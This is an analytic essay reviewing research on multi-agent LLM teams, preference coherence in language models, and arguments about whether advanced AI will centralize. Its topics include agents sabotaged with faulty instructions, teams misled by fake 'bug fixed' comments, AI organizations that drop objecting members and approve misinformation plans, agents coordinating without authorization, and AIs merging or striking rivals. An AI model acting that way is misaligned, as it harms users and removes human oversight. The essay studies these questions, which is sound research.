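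Kim and colleagues' main rule is that teams rarely help on tasks where a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because their 260 results come from only six sets of tasks, and results from the same set tend to be correlated. Once they account for this, the relationship between the single agent's success rate and the benefit of adding agents is no longer statistically significant. They still find that success is generally higher on tasks that are easier for single agents, but that is less surprising. However, the rule does fit 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with one of the two task sets they added later.

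They also tried three newer models on web research. The best team raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. For each model, their formula had wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best.

### How far mistakes spread

Ngo's trade-off, in its simplest form, implies that centralized teams should cope worse with mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the records of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, on a scale where the single agent counts as 1.

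| | Growth of errors | Tasks failed | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 52.3% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 44.3 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 53.7% | 27.7 |

By this measure, centralized teams contained mistakes better than any other kind of team. They also forgot earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 11.2% for decentralized teams and 24.1% for independent ones. These results count against the simple form of the trade-off between efficiency and robustness.

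The advantage looks much smaller in the second column. Independent teams had 17 times the error growth of a single agent but failed only 1.2 times as often, and decentralized teams failed slightly less often than centralized ones. In the statistical model, error growth doesn't predict success on its own once the other factors are included. Debating agents also check each other's work, so the results are better evidence for checking than for central control.

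The independent teams are also a poor test of redundancy. In the simple failure model, redundancy helped through majority voting, but Kim and colleagues left out any vote or comparison to isolate the effect of working in parallel.

### Teams with a faulty member

A more direct test of robustness is to sabotage one agent in the team. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, did this to six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages, and they didn't tell the other agents. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation, and judging which of two texts was better.

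Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where agents talk as equals. In hierarchical teams, which have a higher-level agent above others who talk among themselves, it fell by only 5.5%. (The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams under the two methods, which doesn't match.)

This result also favors centralized teams, but it mixes the effect of having a center with the effect of having spare workers. In the hierarchical teams, several agents worked on the same problem, so the agent at the top could compare their answers. A linear team has only one coder, so if that coder is faulty, there is no second program to compare.

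Huang and colleagues also never sabotaged the top agent in their main test. In a smaller programming test, they moved the fault to the agents that assign work. One system scored 29.3 with a faulty worker and 25.3 with a faulty task-giver, and another scored 26.8 and 22.0. These results fit Ngo's worry about attackers who corrupt a leader. A leader that is weak but not corrupted may matter less. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families.

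Huang and colleagues then tried two repairs. One told every agent that it could challenge the work it received, which distributes the job of checking. The other added an inspector that read and corrected every message, which centralizes it. These are the programming scores for one linear team, which scored 76.2 without faults:

| | No repair | Challenges | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
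| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Faulty messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Each repair recovered at least three-quarters of the loss, and neither was consistently better. Letting subagents object can evidently make a team more robust, even when they all run on the same model and could have been put under a supervisor instead.

Checks of either kind fail when the checkers share a weakness. In one case, agents noticed a bug in a program but accepted the program unfixed after someone added a comment saying the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues found that such comments could mislead all six systems.

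### Copies share their mistakes

Most teams consist of copies of one model with different instructions, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair among N agents has a correlation of ρ, a standard formula from statistics makes them worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty agents are worth 1.9 independent ones and a thousand are worth just under 2.

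Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this loss of independence in teams of up to thirty agents, mostly small open models. On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one model agreed almost completely before exchanging any messages, and the answers of thirty debating copies varied about as much as those of 1.2 independent agents. On arithmetic problems, where a wrong answer could be any number, the answers of thirty copies varied about as much as those of 6 independent agents when each copy reconsidered its own answer, but only as much as those of 1.8 when the copies debated.

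Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often the agents were right or wrong on the same questions, which matters because agreement alone might just mean that the copies were all right. Adding agents soon stopped helping by that measure too. Debate improved individual answers, but on the arithmetic problems, showing agents irrelevant text from other problems gave much the same result as letting them reconsider their own answers, so most of the improvement seems to have come from thinking again.

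Only mixing models from three different families made the agents much more independent; reducing the number of messages had little effect. That supports the case for subagents with separate beliefs and methods, but in practice the mixed models also need to be similarly capable. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models for web research, centralized teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made only of the stronger model. Decentralized teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

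Debate can even waste the independence a team starts with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of AI teams, many of whose comparisons set a team against a single attempt by one agent. The team won 123 comparisons, but its advantage disappeared in 53 of them when it was compared instead with several attempts by one model, combined by a method such as voting.

Data from Choi and colleagues (2025), one of the audited studies, show how this happens. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a vote on the answers those five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time. A vote among copies that never talk is also a distributed arrangement, so this result counts against discussion rather than against spreading the decision over several agents.

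Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages can't add information about the answer if every agent starts with the same evidence. Messages can help when each agent knows something different, as workshops do when each has its own customers. Even then, agents may fail to use the messages they receive. In an experiment that divided the evidence among the agents, their debates produced the right answer less often than random guessing.

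Single agents also matched or beat teams when both got the same number of thinking tokens, as Tran and Kiela (2026) found in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They tested three model families on questions that require several linked facts. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent has trouble using all the material it is given.

However, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares repeated attempts and self-correction by single agents with debate and with teams whose agents build on each other's drafts, and finds the teams more efficient when each method has its best settings. Results are hard to compare across studies because they hold different quantities equal, such as thinking tokens, total tokens or money. There is little reason to expect discussion among copies to help much, at least on questions where every agent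 sees the same evidence.

### Better business, worse ethics

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether copies of a well-behaved model keep each other from misbehaving, using twelve tasks where doing the right thing costs money. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models.

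Ten of the tasks put the agents in a consulting company. Each was based on a case where a US federal agency had taken action against a business. For example, a client might ask the agents to increase a regional bank's profit, in a task based on a real bank that had got into trouble for discriminatory lending. The other two were programming tasks. In one, a news site gets more views by recommending misinformation. In the other, a hospital saves money by treating fewer patients, some of whom have sepsis.

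With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better at business than single agents but followed Anthropic's published ethical guidelines less closely. On a seven-point scale, their consulting proposals scored 2.9 points lower for ethics. Single agents refused more requests, but the gap was still 2.3 points when Shen and colleagues left refusals out. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also found the organizations' proposals less ethical.

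One cause was the division of labor. An agent with a broad role often raised ethical concerns, but one that only had to search the web or project revenue did its job without considering them. The other cause was that agents could object but had no veto. When one complained or refused to take part, its colleagues ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. The willing agents could go ahead without the others, much as any one member can approve a project in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy.

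Adding a reviewer wasn't enough to fix this. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, an agent that had designed a fairly balanced news recommender approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation without pointing out the conflict. Huang and colleagues' inspector worked much better, but it was looking for mistakes in code, and tests can't show that all the agents have forgotten an ethical constraint.

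Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting organizations of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that the ethics gap between organizations and single agents didn't depend strongly on structure. It depended more on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly vanished in the consulting and hospital tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. GPT models mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. So training a model to behave well individually sometimes carries over to groups, but nobody can count on that without testing the group.

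### One goal for the whole team

Nearly all the agents in these experiments worked toward a goal that the researchers had given the whole team. They resemble Wei Dai's agents with identical values more than Ngo's subagents with different ones. The experiments can therefore show what happens when several agents share control, but they provide little evidence about agents with different goals.

The closest to an exception is a test in which Shen and colleagues told some of the agents in an organization to ignore ethics. In the organizations with the best trade-offs between business and ethics scores, the agents often all had the same instructions, either ordinary or unethical. This suggests that conflicting aims make a group less efficient. But the agents didn't negotiate how to make decisions together, as Ngo's subagents would, and an instruction to ignore ethics is a crude substitute for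 a set of values.

Researchers also chose how these teams were organized, but agents may organize themselves. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated without authorization during tests in July.

### The case for bounded agents

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building advanced AI as a distributed system of agents, each deliberately limited in what it can know, compute or do. They call an agent bounded with respect to a set of goals if such limits prevent it from achieving all of them perfectly or mean that doing so would take a lot of resources. For example, a calculator is nearly perfect at arithmetic but is bounded with respect to a set of goals that includes proving theorems.

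Hyland and colleagues argue, for example, that a company's AI assistant shouldn't have one agent that can read private data, browse untrustworthy websites and send messages to outsiders, because a malicious website could trick it into leaking the data. Dividing these abilities among separate agents lets designers control and record what passes between them. They argue that this division makes it easier to verify behavior, trace a failure to the part that caused it, and repair that part without disturbing the rest. They also think people know more about governing groups of limited agents, through markets, voting and other institutions, than about steering one very capable mind.

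They accept that such a system would be less generally capable for the same computing power, and they don't claim it is always the better choice. They recognize that an all-powerful orchestrator would bring back the problem they want to avoid, so an orchestrator should have a narrow job, such as passing tasks to the right specialist, or share the work with others that check it. Critical decisions could go to a human.

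Hyland and colleagues argue for the collective abilities of bounded agents mostly by analogy with organisms, firms and scientific communities, and they also cite earlier work on AI teams. These examples make it plausible that limited parts can do impressive things together. They are weaker evidence of safety, since firms also break laws, and Hyland and colleagues list collusion and manipulation of reputations among the problems to solve.

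Restricting what an agent can do is also different from giving it autonomy. A web-search agent with strict permissions may still be unable to refuse any request from its orchestrator. If the other agents on its team run on the same model, the same trick may fool them all, however carefully the designers divide their permissions.

Shen and colleagues' consulting company is a warning for this proposal, because the agents with narrow jobs were the ones that forgot about ethics. Some part of the system needs to see the whole plan, but Hyland and colleagues want to avoid having one part that both sees and controls everything. One possible compromise is an agent that can see the whole plan and stop it but can't give orders. In the consulting company, such an agent couldn't have been dropped from the email list.

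## Whether AI models act more coherently as they become more capable

Most AI teams consist of copies of one model, so how a team behaves depends partly on what that model is like. Training adjusts all of a model's parts toward the same objectives, which might produce an agent with one set of goals. But a language model also learns from text by millions of people who wanted different things, which might give it conflicting goals. If models come closer to maximizing one utility function as they become more capable, that is some evidence that advanced agents will be centralized, at least in the sense of having a single set of goals.

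Xu and Ngo did early work on measuring the coherence of policies in toy environments. Researchers now mostly study language models. Some ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check how well a single utility function fits the answers. Others give a model the same task many times and check whether its mistakes repeat or vary.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated most questions ten times and presented the options in both orders. The models all dated from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were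 among the most capable.

A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the fitted utility function has to allow for noise. Each outcome's utility is a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the kayak has a mean of 1, a parrot has a mean of 0.5, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 76% of the time. The better the fitted function predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

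By this measure, coherence increased with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues gauged by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Cycles also became rarer. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in 25% of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, which is how an expected utility maximizer values them.

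The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how consistently a model favored one outcome when the question was repeated and the order of the options was swapped, and larger models were more decisive. But completeness doesn't require decisiveness, since an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between two outcomes. And a model that can't rank two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B", so its answer doesn't show that it can rank them.

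For example, GPT-4o chose "A" both when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and when the options were swapped. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model uses "always A" to express indifference, and they show that counting such answers as 50–50 makes utility functions fit better. However, an indifferent model should take the money as soon as the sum rises to $3,001. A model with a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, might keep answering "A" until the sum is thousands of dollars higher. The example includes no sums between $3,000 and $10,000, so it is consistent with both indifference and a preferential gap.

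### How order, wording and context change the answers

Some readers objected that the order of the options sometimes affected an answer more than the options did. Averaging over both orders corrects for a simple preference for "A", and order effects were rarer in the larger models, but they persist. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' choices between investment portfolios contained almost no cycles, yet all except one of the open-weight models tended to favor the option listed first. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that changing the prompt can make a model favor a different category of options, often for no obvious reason.

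Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept much the same utilities when the questions were translated, contained typing errors, had different labels or came after unrelated software logs. But none of these changes gave the models a different reason for choosing.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences change with context. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings were broadly stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

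The rates at which models would trade one outcome for another varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given region for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

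Claude was among the models most sensitive to context, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. This could be evidence against the idea that capability brings coherence, or it could reflect skill at adapting to context, since a good writer also picks different material for a school essay and a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. The results do show that a utility function measured in one context is a poor guide to the finer trade-offs in another.

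Other tests cast doubt on the trend. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies statements by degrees and checks whether a model's preferences change sensibly with them. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. Whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than its size. A model's numerical judgments can also be inconsistent. If it estimates that a sofa is worth $500 to a customer and a chair $300, it should estimate that the customer needs $200 in compensation for getting the chair instead. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests for this kind of agreement and doesn't find it.

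The finding that large models rarely have cyclic preferences seems solid. It is much less clear that they have stable exchange rates, or that newer and larger models keep getting more coherent.

### Whether models work for what they prefer

An agent that maximizes utility also has to act on its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These answers are still only statements, so they don't show whether the models would act on their preferences.

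Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, and the fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They promised the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other models judged the two pieces of work without seeing the promises.

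| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Working toward a preferred outcome did not detectably improve the models' work, although urging them to do better clearly did. The test is well designed, but the high- and low-ranked outcomes were often both good, such as saving lives in two different countries, and a person who preferred one might try equally hard for either. The models produced worse work for harmful causes, so they don't ignore consequences altogether. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier research by Slama and colleagues in which a model's preferences predicted its refusals and its advice about donations. So a model's stated preferences may guide some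 decisions without being a general source of motivation.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

Suppose two models each estimate five times how many chairs fit in a delivery van, and the right answer is 10. One model's estimates cluster around 13, while the other's are scattered around 11:

| | Steady model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|
| Five estimates | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 7, 8, 11, 14, 15 |
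| Average estimate | 13 | 11 |
| Bias squared | (13 − 10)² = 9 | (11 − 10)² = 1 |
| Variance | 2 | 10 |
| Average squared error | 11 | 11 |
| Variance as a share of error | 18% | 91% |

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance between each answer and that average. The average squared error equals bias squared plus variance. The two models are equally inaccurate, but the steady model's mistakes look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal, such as overfilling the van.

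Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the variance share for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. For multiple choice, they used a version of the calculation designed for probabilities.

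The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance still accounted for a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, though their accuracy was about the same.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller variance share on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with size, and the results there were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so the variance share rose.

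### The dispute over "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AIs may cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error due to variance isn't incoherence in the ordinary sense. If a nearly perfect model made only a few mistakes, all different, variance would account for close to 100% of its error, but nobody would call it incoherent.

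The scoring of software repairs illustrates the problem. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in four attempts out of five. Its average score is 0.8 and the target is 1, so the bias squared is 0.04, the variance is 0.16 and the variance share is 80%. For any single test the model sometimes fails, the variance share equals the pass rate. A model that improves from passing half the time to passing nine times in ten therefore counts as more incoherent on that test, even though it behaves more consistently. This makes comparisons between weaker and stronger models hard to interpret, but it can't easily explain the result for longer attempts, because longer and shorter attempts had similar scores.

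A reply on the study's behalf agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, accepts that the relationship with model size is complex but says that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of three settings. One is the toy networks, and the other is a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of animals, organizations and AI models. The survey is weak evidence about what training does. His evidence on task length is stronger, because the relationship appeared in every setting.

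Even there, the cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. In that case, the questions would make the answers vary more, whichever model was reasoning. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

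The study's newest language models date from 2025, and no replication on models released since mid-2026 seems to have appeared.

### Consistent choices and inconsistent work

Models can have consistent preferences between outcomes and still fail in inconsistent ways. Choosing between a kayak and a parrot takes one word, but repairing software can take many steps, each of which can go wrong. If a model always wants the same repair but has a 1% chance of a random error at each step, it will complete a ten-step job without error about 90% of the time and a hundred-step job about 37% of the time.

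Mazeika and colleagues combine many answers to each question, which removes much of the random variation that Hägele and colleagues measure. If the scattered model in the van example averaged five independent estimates each time, its variance would fall from 10 to 2 and its squared error from 11 to 3. The steady model's squared error would fall only from 11 to 9.4. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions. Averaging is harder for an agent acting in the world, because it often can't undo its first attempt.

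Models can also get better at long tasks while the variance share grows, because they can fail less often at a given length even as a larger share of the remaining failures is erratic. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. In January 2026, it estimated that the length of task the best models complete half the time had been doubling about every 89 days since 2024.

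Random errors matter less than conflicting goals in judging whether a model's agency is centralized. A firm whose clerks make typing errors is still run from headquarters. *The Hot Mess of AI* is therefore evidence that current models fall short of ideal maximizers on long tasks, but not that they contain subagents.

### Looking for subagents inside one network

A model that contained subagents might make choices that no single ranking explains. Suppose it ranks tables over beds over stools 60% of the time, and stools over tables over beds the other 40%. It then always chooses tables over beds, and chooses beds over stools 60% of the time. If it had one ranking and the same random noise on every outcome, it would choose tables over stools at least as often as it makes either of these choices, and therefore always, but it does so only 60% of the time.

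*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tests, even with the wording and the order of options held fixed. It also reports that several hidden rankings predict the models' choices better than one does.

This is the closest behavioral evidence for something like subagents, but the violations could have other causes. The utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fit allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. If a model is sure about tables and beds but very unsure about stools, it might choose tables over beds 95% of the time and either over stools only 65% of the time, which also breaks the rule. A model might also have several rankings because it interprets the question in several ways, rather than because it has several subagents.

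Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the network. Suppose a network that designs furniture chooses solid, plain chairs over both cheap ones and carved ones. A single part might score plain chairs highest, or plain chairs might be a compromise between one part that pursues profit and another that pursues craftsmanship. A researcher who found the craftsmanship part could switch it off. If the profit part were a subagent, the network should then choose cheap chairs and also pursue profit competently in decisions about wages and advertising. Damage to a single scoring system would be more likely to make the network's choices worse in general.

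Mazeika and colleagues examined networks with linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Information about an outcome's overall utility is therefore present in the network, but it may not affect the network's choices. The result also doesn't rule out subagents, because a compromise between one that values profit and one that values craftsmanship would also give each outcome an overall score.

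None of these studies switched off a suspected subagent to see whether another took over, and Lee and colleagues offer only a theory, so we don't yet know whether current networks contain any subagents.

### What machine-learning practice suggests

Wyeth claims that the best AI systems don't look like coalitions. Part of his evidence is that the strongest game-playing agents aren't ten separate agents joined together. The closest thing to a successful coalition he mentions is the random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. Random forests do better than single trees on some problems, but they have only one level of parts, and he thinks each tree is too simple to count as a subagent with values. He also argues that computers aren't built from agents the way animals are built from cells, because transistors have no goals and agency first appears when someone trains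 a model on the whole machine.

AlphaZero and related systems, which learned to play board games at a very high level, are a partial exception. They have separate components for modeling the game and evaluating positions, much like an agent with separate beliefs and goals. But another component suggests promising moves, which makes the separation less clear. Wyeth thinks the later, stronger versions were somewhat more integrated, and he grants that this fits Ngo's view that beliefs and goals are hard to separate.

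The argument works well against the claim that engineers must design powerful systems as coalitions. It is much weaker evidence about what training produces inside a system designed as one piece, and Wyeth allows that language models may include subagents. It also relies on systems that did well at known games and benchmarks. Those mostly reward efficiency in foreseen situations, where Ngo also expects centralized agents to do better.

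## Whether advanced AI will end up centralized, and what follows for safety

Current AI systems may be a poor guide to later ones, because an AI that can rewrite itself, merge with others or stop them from developing could end up with a structure that no developer chose. There are four arguments that such abilities would produce centralized agents, though some point only to a single set of goals and others to a single decision-maker.

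### An agent that edits out its own waste

Omohundro's argument about self-improvement applies most directly to an agent that can edit its own code. According to the argument, if the agent's subagents work against each other, it will notice the waste and edit itself until it has one utility function. This assumes that the agent can recognize the waste, that editing itself is safe and takes few resources, and that a single utility function is the only good repair. Thornley's rule casts doubt on the last assumption, because an agent can also avoid losses by remembering what it has turned down. It's also unclear which subagents would do the editing. A committee whose members all have vetoes will change itself only in ways that every member accepts, so it would need something like Wentworth and Lorell's contracts to reach a single utility function.

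Protection against unforeseen trouble also looks like waste until the trouble arrives. An agent that reviewed its records and removed whatever had never helped would abolish the foreman's veto long before the winter when the glue failed. Self-editing probably pushes agents toward centralization, but this is weak evidence that the edited agents will do better in the long run.

### Copies, mergers and binding agreements

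Wei Dai expects agents with identical values to outcompete groups whose members want different things. His reasoning goes back to *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which compares AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because the staff of a bigger company may pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. Two AIs could merge by building a third that pursues a compromise between their goals. If the new AI wants what they designed it to want, nobody has to supervise it, so merging could work much better for AIs than for companies.

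In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) applied similar reasoning to the size of organizations that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. In human companies, coordination costs grow faster than the number of employees. Suppose each worker produces 10 and coordinating each pair of workers costs 0.05. A company of 200 has 19,900 pairs, so its net output is 2,000 − 995 = 1,005. A company of 400 has 79,800 pairs, so its net output is only 4,000 − 3,990 = 10. If AI workers with identical goals reduced the cost per pair to 0.005, the size with the highest net output would rise from about 200 workers to about 2,000.

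For AIs that start with different goals, the argument depends heavily on binding agreements. One contributor to the debate imagines that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war, and that the war would cost each country $1 trillion. Both would do better to roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B on nine of the numbers. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway when it loses the roll, and B's chance of being conquered rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99%. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but A could then take the compensation back.

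Dai developed the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggesting that AIs could become unified agents by combining their utility functions. One objection is that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine. Defenders answer that AIs whose goals are easy to separate from the rest of the program could merge, and would then outcompete the AIs that couldn't. This answer fails if separating the goals makes an AI much less intelligent, which it might do if Ngo is right that agents build goals and beliefs out of the same concepts.

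The terms of a merger would also depend on what each AI could do without one. If an AI that wants paperclips could destroy half of what the other AI values, the merged AI would make more paperclips. Critics worry that this rewards AIs for building weapons before they negotiate. The reply is that both sides can predict how an arms race would end and agree to the terms it would lead to, without racing. That seems right if the AIs know each other's abilities, but doubtful if they can bluff.

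A merger of AIs doesn't have to produce an expected utility maximizer. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed that two expected utility maximizers might refuse to merge into a third but agree to merge into an agent that isn't one. For example, if Alice and Bob want different cakes, they might insist on an agent that prefers tossing a coin between the cakes to getting either one for certain, which no expected utility maximizer does.

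### Organs and rivals

Wyeth thinks that agents in a coalition turn into parts of a machine with an increasingly unified purpose if they cooperate closely enough. He compares any subagents of a highly optimized agent to the members of a Portuguese man o' war. He also cites Scott Garrabrant's observation that a kidney looks less like an independent agent than a single cell does.

The argument assumes that selection acts on the whole colony and that its members can't leave. The man o' war meets both conditions. Its members also grow from a single egg and share their genes, which leaves them with little to disagree about. Copies of one AI might be in a similar position, but AIs with different goals would not be unless somebody first changed what they wanted. (Ngo chose not to argue about the biology, because he thought his intuitions and Wyeth's were too far apart to settle in writing.)

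One reader of Ngo's slides expects centralization to happen much more suddenly. On this view, the present variety of AI systems will last only until one AI can stop the others from progressing. It would then do so, because it couldn't safely let a rival with different goals become stronger than itself. If two AIs reached that point together, they would cooperate to stop the rest. Another reader suspects there may never be much variety, because the many AI agents working in parallel might basically share goals and be overseen much more strictly than people ever are.

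Whether an AI should attack depends on what it expects from peace. Suppose two AIs each control half the world's computers, and the loser of a fight gets nothing. If an AI's utility is proportional to what it controls, it should attack when its chance of winning is above 50%. If its utility is the square root of what it controls, half the computers are worth √0.5 ≈ 0.71 times as much as all of them, so it needs a 71% chance. But if this second AI thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will eventually destroy it, peace is worth only 0.6 × 0.71 ≈ 0.42, so it should attack when its chance of winning is above about 42%.

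This argument depends mostly on fear of the rival, which a treaty that both sides could enforce would remove. The better AIs are at making binding agreements, the more reason they have to merge and the less reason they have to strike first. A group of AIs could also suppress its rivals together while keeping its own members fairly autonomous, which would produce a monopoly but not a centralized agent.

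### Dictatorships and democracies

Ngo accepts that coalitions are unstable in one way, since countries often fall into dictatorship. But he thinks they have a kind of stability dictatorships lack, because countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by countries that don't.

The example of the furniture makers shows how both claims could be true. Suppose the centralized firm and the federation start at the same size. The firm grows by 3% a year and the federation by 2.5%, but each year there is a 1% chance that some unforeseen disaster halves the firm. The firm has an 82% chance of avoiding disaster for its first twenty years, which would leave it 10% larger than the federation. Over five hundred years it would suffer about five disasters on average, and five would leave it about 36% as large as the federation. Competition would usually favor the firm over a few decades, but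 would favor the federation over centuries.

Ngo's argument therefore depends on competition lasting until the disasters happen. If the firm can use its early lead to buy the federation, nobody is left to overtake it. The firm is still as fragile as before, but when it collapses, nothing is ready to replace it. This is why the argument about suppressing rivals threatens Ngo's view more than the other arguments do.

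One commenter makes a different objection, that democracies may have been competitive only under temporary conditions. They became more or less dominant from the eighteenth century onward. Once AI can do all office work, and perhaps most manual work, wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. The commenter thinks dictatorships and plutocracies would then be viable again and might overtake democracies. A plausible reason is that a government has to give skilled workers some freedom only as long as it needs them, rather than machines, to run its economy.

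This is a serious objection to the historical analogy, but it affects subagents only if a center can do without them in the same way. A center that can replace a foreman's labor may still need his independent judgment about glue. His autonomy becomes less valuable as the center becomes more reliable, but automating ordinary work doesn't by itself make the center reliable in situations nobody has seen before.

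### How good a planner would have to be

Ngo expects coalitional agents and agents like AIXI to converge in the limit of optimality, where an agent plans so well that it can take every consideration into account. Until then, he expects the coalitional picture to describe real agents much better than AIXI does. He thinks AIXI will become relevant again only when an agent can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, which he considers well past superintelligence.

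Stockfish's model of the rules of chess is always right, an advantage that more computing power wouldn't provide in other domains. An agent whose model of the world predicts each step of a plan correctly 99% of the time has only about a 60% chance of predicting fifty steps in a row. Searching more plans with the same model doesn't help, and can even hurt, because the search may settle on the plan whose flaws the model is worst at detecting.

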